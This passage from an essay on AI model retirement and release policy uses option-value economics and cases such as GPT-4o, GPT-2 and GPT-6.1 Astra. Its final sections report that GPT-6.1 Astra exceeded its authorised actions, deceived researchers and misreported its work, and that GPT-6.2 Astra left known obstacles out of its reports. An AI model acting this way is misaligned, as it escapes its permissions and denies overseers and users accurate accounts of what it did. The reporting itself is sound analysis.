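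The fall in usage doesn't mean that everyone's dependence fell. Many people had used GPT‑4o because it was the default, and they switched to GPT‑5 when that became the default. They may never have depended on GPT‑4o very much. OpenAI had also made GPT‑4o less reliable as a companion. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT‑4o.

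Suppose nine million people would each lose 1 unit of wellbeing if GPT‑4o disappeared, and another million would each lose 10, for a total loss of 19 million units. If the nine million then move to a newer model, the number of dependent users falls by 90 percent, but the total loss from withdrawal falls by only 47 percent, to 10 million units. The people who stay longest are likely to be those who would lose the most, so withdrawing a model can do a lot of harm even when only a small percentage of its users remain.

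The retirement shows that OpenAI could withstand the consequences of withdrawing the model, but it is weaker evidence of how much the withdrawal hurt those users. More people posted under #keep4o in February than during the first removal, yet the company didn't change its mind. It may have judged that running an old model for 0.1 percent of users was not worth the expense, or that GPT‑4o was harming some of them, as plaintiffs allege in lawsuits over the model.

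OpenAI also had an easier task than a company stepping back for safety, because it was moving people to newer models that were better at most things. After a failed deployment step, the replacement may be an older, less capable model that can't do some of the work people now rely on. Users who moved to GPT‑5.2 stopped depending on GPT‑4o, but they may have depended on ChatGPT as much as before.

### Notice, continued access and preserved weights

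Providers can plan a retirement so that people lose less, but many don't. Do and colleagues found that the company gave no adequate warning in 20 of their 30 cases and no practical help in 22. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities about AI companions, found no major platform that had deliberately designed how these relationships end.

Under its current API policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews. It can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for the two remaining main versions of GPT‑4o, although it classes them as neither previews nor specialised versions and cites no safety problem. It gave six months for GPT‑5. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. A specific notice period is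 more useful to customers than a promise of plenty of notice because they can check whether the company has kept to it.

ChatGPT users have had less consistent notice of model removals. OpenAI gave them 15 days for GPT‑4o, then 30 for GPT‑4.5 and 90 for o3 later in 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. After the first removal, Platformer argued that people need at least several months to phase out one model and try others, except when a model threatens catastrophic harm.

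Advance notice helps only if people use the time to prepare. Developers can run the same requests through both models and compare the results, which OpenAI recommends before switching. Someone attached to a chatbot can save old conversations and say goodbye, but may also become more attached in that time. Keeping an old model available carries the same risk. A provider could reduce that risk by offering the old model only to existing users, so that nobody new comes to depend on it.

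Some companies have let users keep part of what they had. When Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, turned to business customers, it let users export their conversations. Embodied, which made the robot Moxie for children aged five to ten, ran out of money and released software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. OpenAI sometimes sells developers dedicated machines so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date, though few individuals could afford this.

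Preserving a retired model's weights, as Anthropic has committed to do, lets a company bring the model back later but doesn't help users in the meantime. Some #keep4o campaigners want OpenAI to go further. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that in October 2026 one of them proposed that the company publish GPT‑4o's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods. Publishing the weights would end users' dependence on OpenAI's decisions, since anyone with enough hardware could keep the model running. But OpenAI could then never withdraw it, whatever the courts decide about the harm it did.

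In an emergency, a provider may have no time to give notice. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but the model had been public for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. After a year, the same order would have done far more damage. Customers can limit the damage by keeping a second model ready and regularly sending it some of their real work, which would reveal any prompts that fail on it. A clinic can have its doctors do a share of their colonoscopies without AI and track how many adenomas they find. Both precautions are an ongoing burden, and a provider can't take them for its customers.

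## How much the ability to step back is worth

A customer that keeps a second model ready pays for it every month, and a provider that starts with a small trial delays some of its revenue. Whether these precautions are worth the cost depends on how much anyone gains from being able to step back. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land.

### Option value

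Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered irreversible projects with uncertain consequences. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If planners wait, they can still build the road later, but once they build it, they can't bring back the forests. Waiting therefore has a benefit, called option value, when planners expect to learn more, and they miss this benefit if they compare only average costs and benefits.

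Suppose the road is worth 10 and the forest is worth either 4 or 14, with equal chances, so 9 on average. Planners who compare averages build the road and get 10. Planners who first find out what the forest is worth build the road if the forest is worth 4 and keep the forest if it is worth 14, so they get 12 on average. The option value is the difference, 2.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is

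option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

B₀ is the later benefit without the project, B₁ is the later benefit with it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The planners choose after learning the facts in the first term and before learning them in the second. The result is never negative, because planners who learn the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. It is zero if waiting teaches them nothing that would change their choice.

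Some irreversible projects are worth starting despite the option value of waiting. The Paris planners, for example, should build at once if waiting would mean losing 3 units of traffic benefits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which planners then weigh against its costs as usual. But Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

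### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a developer with a new AI model. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the model is sound, it brings a benefit of b in each of T periods, compared with keeping the old one. There is a chance p that it has a serious fault, in which case it does harm of h per period until the developer reverses the release, d periods later. A share r of the harm then continues for the rest of the T periods. The expected value of releasing the model now is

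value = (1 − p)bT − ph[d + r(T − d)]

The term in square brackets counts periods of harm, with d periods at the full rate before the reversal and T − d at the reduced rate after it. Suppose p = 0.1, b = 1, h = 20, T = 20 and d = 1. The benefit term is 0.9 × 20, or 18, and each full period of harm subtracts 0.1 × 20, or 2. If r is 0.05, the bracketed term is 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.95, so the value is 18 − 2 × 1.95, or 14.1.

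| Share of harm that continues (r) | Value of releasing now | Chance of a fault at which the value is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | −3 | 8.7% |
| 1 | −22 | 4.8% |

The value falls to zero when r is about 0.42. So whether the developer should release a model could depend on the form of release, even if the model and its chance of a fault are the same. An r of 0.05 might suit a hosted chatbot whose likely faults are mostly annoying. An r of 1 suits released weights, which nobody can recall. A hosted agent that can send messages or publish code could be anywhere between the two.

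The last column shows how sure the developer needs to be that there is no serious fault. When r is 0.05, the developer can accept a chance of a serious fault about seven times as high as when r is 1.

Reversing a release faster helps most when little harm remains afterward. Each extra period before the reversal adds a loss of 2(1 − r), which is 1.9 when r is 0.05, 1 when r is 0.5, and 0 when r is 1. A company whose model has lasting effects may therefore gain more from finding ways to repair them than from reversing the release faster.

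### Holding an irreversible release

Suppose the developer wants to release the weights, so r is 1, but delays the release by one period to test the model. If the test catches every serious fault, the developer releases only sound models and gets 0.9 × 19, or 17.1. Without the test, its best choice would be not to release the model, which is worth zero, so the option value is 17.1.

If the test never reveals the fault, releasing the model after the hold is worth −20.9, slightly better than −22 only because the expected loss starts one period later. The test has to catch at least 55 percent of serious faults for the release to be worthwhile. A hold is worth little if the developer just waits for it to end without testing the model.

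If the chance of a serious fault were below about 1 in 400, the developer would lose more than it gained by waiting a period for even a perfect test. But the developer would need strong evidence to be that confident, and most of that evidence would have to come from testing.

### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is that r tends to grow with time, as people copy a model's output and come to depend on the model. Suppose r is 0.05 if the developer reverses the release after one period, and rises by 0.05 with each further period. If the reversal takes five periods, r is 0.25 and the value of the release is only 0.5, compared with 6.5 if r had stayed at 0.05. A developer that assumes it can always reverse a release later may find that the option has lost most of its value by the time it is needed.

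The example also has only one kind of fault, and the developer knows in advance how much harm it does. Real faults range from putting odd characters in an answer to helping someone make a biological weapon, and a tiny chance of the worst ones can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the example, reversal harms no one, although in practice users who depend on the new model would be worse off.

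Some of the example's omissions make stepping back look less valuable than it is. In the example, a faulty model stays worthless, but a real developer can often repair the fault and try again.

Finally, a pause can be dangerous in practice, and the developer also loses the benefits it would have had in that period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a developer should add a period of safety research, including the risk the developer runs during that period. Research done early protects against more of the later danger, but it may be out of date by the time stronger models arrive, and those models may make research more productive. The paper finds that doing the research first is best if research stays equally productive and its lessons carry over fully to later models. Otherwise, it may be better to do the research later.

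Withholding open weights may also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the delay separately for each group. An attacker who can switch to a similar model loses little time, while a defender without a good substitute may lose months.

### The order and size of steps

A developer should generally take reversible steps first and leave irreversible ones until it has learned what it can from the others. For an open-weight model, this means hosting it before releasing the weights. In the example, suppose the developer hosts the model for everyone for one period, withdraws it if a serious fault appears, and otherwise publishes the weights. If hosting always reveals any serious fault, and only 5 percent of the harm continues after withdrawal, the plan is worth 14.1, compared with −22 for publishing the weights at once. If hosting reveals fewer than about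 61 percent of serious faults, the plan's value is negative.

This calculation treats the hosted and open versions as equally useful. If they were, the developer would have no reason to publish the weights. Any reason to publish has to come from the extra benefits of openness, such as users' freedom from the provider's decisions.

Smaller steps help in a similar way. Suppose the developer hosts the model for a tenth of its users in the first period and for everyone afterward if no fault appears. The developer gives up most of the first period's benefit but avoids nine-tenths of the harm from a fault. The value rises from 14.1 to 16.8, again assuming the trial always reveals the fault.

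The size of the trial should depend on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish what people can learn without starting a project from what they can learn only by doing some of it. A biologist can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting any trees, but an oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. They agree that the need to drill strengthens the case for some development. How much drilling this justifies depends on how soon additional wells stop adding information, and if one well reveals everything, it justifies only one.

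AI developers face both situations. They can test a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without releasing it, but may not learn how it changes users' habits over several months until people have used it for that long. A small trial, like the 1 percent rollout considered earlier for the GPT‑4o update, can reveal common faults but not very rare ones.

The theory is less clear-cut when a step can be any size than when the choice is all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back from irreversible investment applies more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

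Customers can use the same approach when they adopt AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Greater uncertainty about where the technology is going makes piloting and waiting more valuable, but it doesn't change the value of deploying fully right away, at least when the payoff rises linearly with the technology. If the company's system is modular enough, though, deploying fully right away becomes the best choice, presumably because the company can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

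A developer can also choose who gets a hosted model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders of computer systems. A public release gives both sides the new model, whereas an early release to defenders leaves attackers one generation behind. The defenders' welfare depended mainly on the gap between the two sides, and much less on how capable the models were. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to businesses first so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this choice, because attackers can download them as soon as defenders can.

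### GPT-2's staged release

The best-known staged release of an AI model used open weights. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs of English. The company worried that people would use it to produce deceptive text, so it published only the smallest version, with about 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

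OpenAI could not have reversed any of these releases, but it could stop before the next one. Each stage therefore put only limited capability permanently out of its control and gave it a few months to look for misuse. This worked only to the extent that people's use of a small model could predict their use of a larger one.

OpenAI later came to see its approach to GPT‑2 as too cautious. In a statement quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it had expected a sudden leap to world-changing AI and so had treated existing systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". It now expects more gradual progress and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

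The writer quoting OpenAI warns against calling the decision foolish just because it looks silly now, which seems right. In the worked example, nine models out of ten turn out to be sound, but delaying release to test them is still the right decision for all ten. To show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT‑2, a critic would need to argue that the company should have known in February 2019 that the danger was small, or that it could not have learned anything from the staged release.

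### Does easy rollback justify lighter testing?

If a developer can withdraw a model quickly, it might reasonably test it less. The worked example partly supports this. A perfect one-period test raises the value of the easily reversed release by only 3, from 14.1 to 17.1, compared with a gain of 17.1 for the open weights. Each period of testing delays release and loses 0.9 in benefits, so if the test were perfect, the developer should be willing to test for up to about four periods before hosting the model and up to 19 before releasing the weights.

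Caution may also slow learning. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers proposals to delay AI until people understand its harms. He argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals them sooner. The argument is stronger when society can reverse the adoption. Gans is writing about how quickly society should adopt AI, but the same reasoning can support companies testing each model less, since a day of use by a million people may reveal more than a month of laboratory tests.

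Companies may use rollback as an excuse for weak tests, because a company doesn't bear all the harm its model does. Suppose it bears a fifth of the harm, so that h is 4 for the company, but receives the whole benefit. If r is 0.05, releasing the model now is worth 17.22 to the company, and waiting one period for a perfect test is worth 17.1. It would skip the test, even though the test is worth 3 units to everyone together. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a related result for new technologies in general, which is that firms adopt them inefficiently when they don't take all the damage to society into account. In the paper's model, society does best by starting slowly and speeding up as it learns about the risks.

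Weaker tests can also make the rollback less useful. If a company never wrote a test for flattery, it won't have one to run after the launch, and will take longer to notice the problem. Suppose lighter testing doubles the chance of releasing a serious fault, from 0.1 to 0.2, and lengthens the time to reversal from one period to five. Even with r still at 0.05, the value of the release falls from 14.1 to −7.

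There is little direct evidence on whether companies test less because they can roll back. The case for testing less is much stronger for some faults than for others. A company can sensibly rely on rollback for a model that formats tables badly, but not for one that might give dangerous medical advice or break into other people's computers, since those faults can do lasting harm within hours even if the model is easy to withdraw. So it makes more sense to decide how much to test for each kind of fault than to set one standard for every hosted model.

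### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, a model it could have hosted and later withdrawn. It had planned to launch the model in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected a major improvement on GPT‑6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

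New Vision's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. Jain said the model was better than earlier ones in some ways but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what it was authorised to do and on telling users what work it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than its predecessors.

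These two faults are especially bad together because an agent that exceeds its permissions can do things that are hard to undo, and if it also misreports its work, users will take longer to find out. In the worked example's terms, r and d are both high. The tests also changed p. Before testing, a developer has to weigh a possible fault against the likely benefits, and easy rollback can justify taking the chance. Once the developer has found a serious fault, p is 1, and easy rollback no longer justifies release, because releasing the model is worth −39 even if r is only 0.05.

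The hold kept the model from OpenAI's customers, but it couldn't prevent harm from OpenAI's own use of the model. Gangwar reports that during internal testing the model had already tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but shouldn't have been the one to make it. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI's competitors might not hold back a model in the same position. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can resist commercial pressure, but it is only one case. Outsiders can't tell how often companies have released models with similar results.

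Jain also didn't specify in the statement which scores would have been acceptable. At Susquehanna, the NRC knew the stress limits before PPL raised the reactor's power, so it could check whether the company had stayed within them. Without a published limit, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to its next model.

OpenAI said it would keep using GPT‑6.1 Astra's base model to build later versions of GPT‑6 while it worked on the faults. It didn't hold back GPT‑6.1 Terra, which is covered in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26. In November it released GPT‑6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises the company's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That problem is close to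 one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra.
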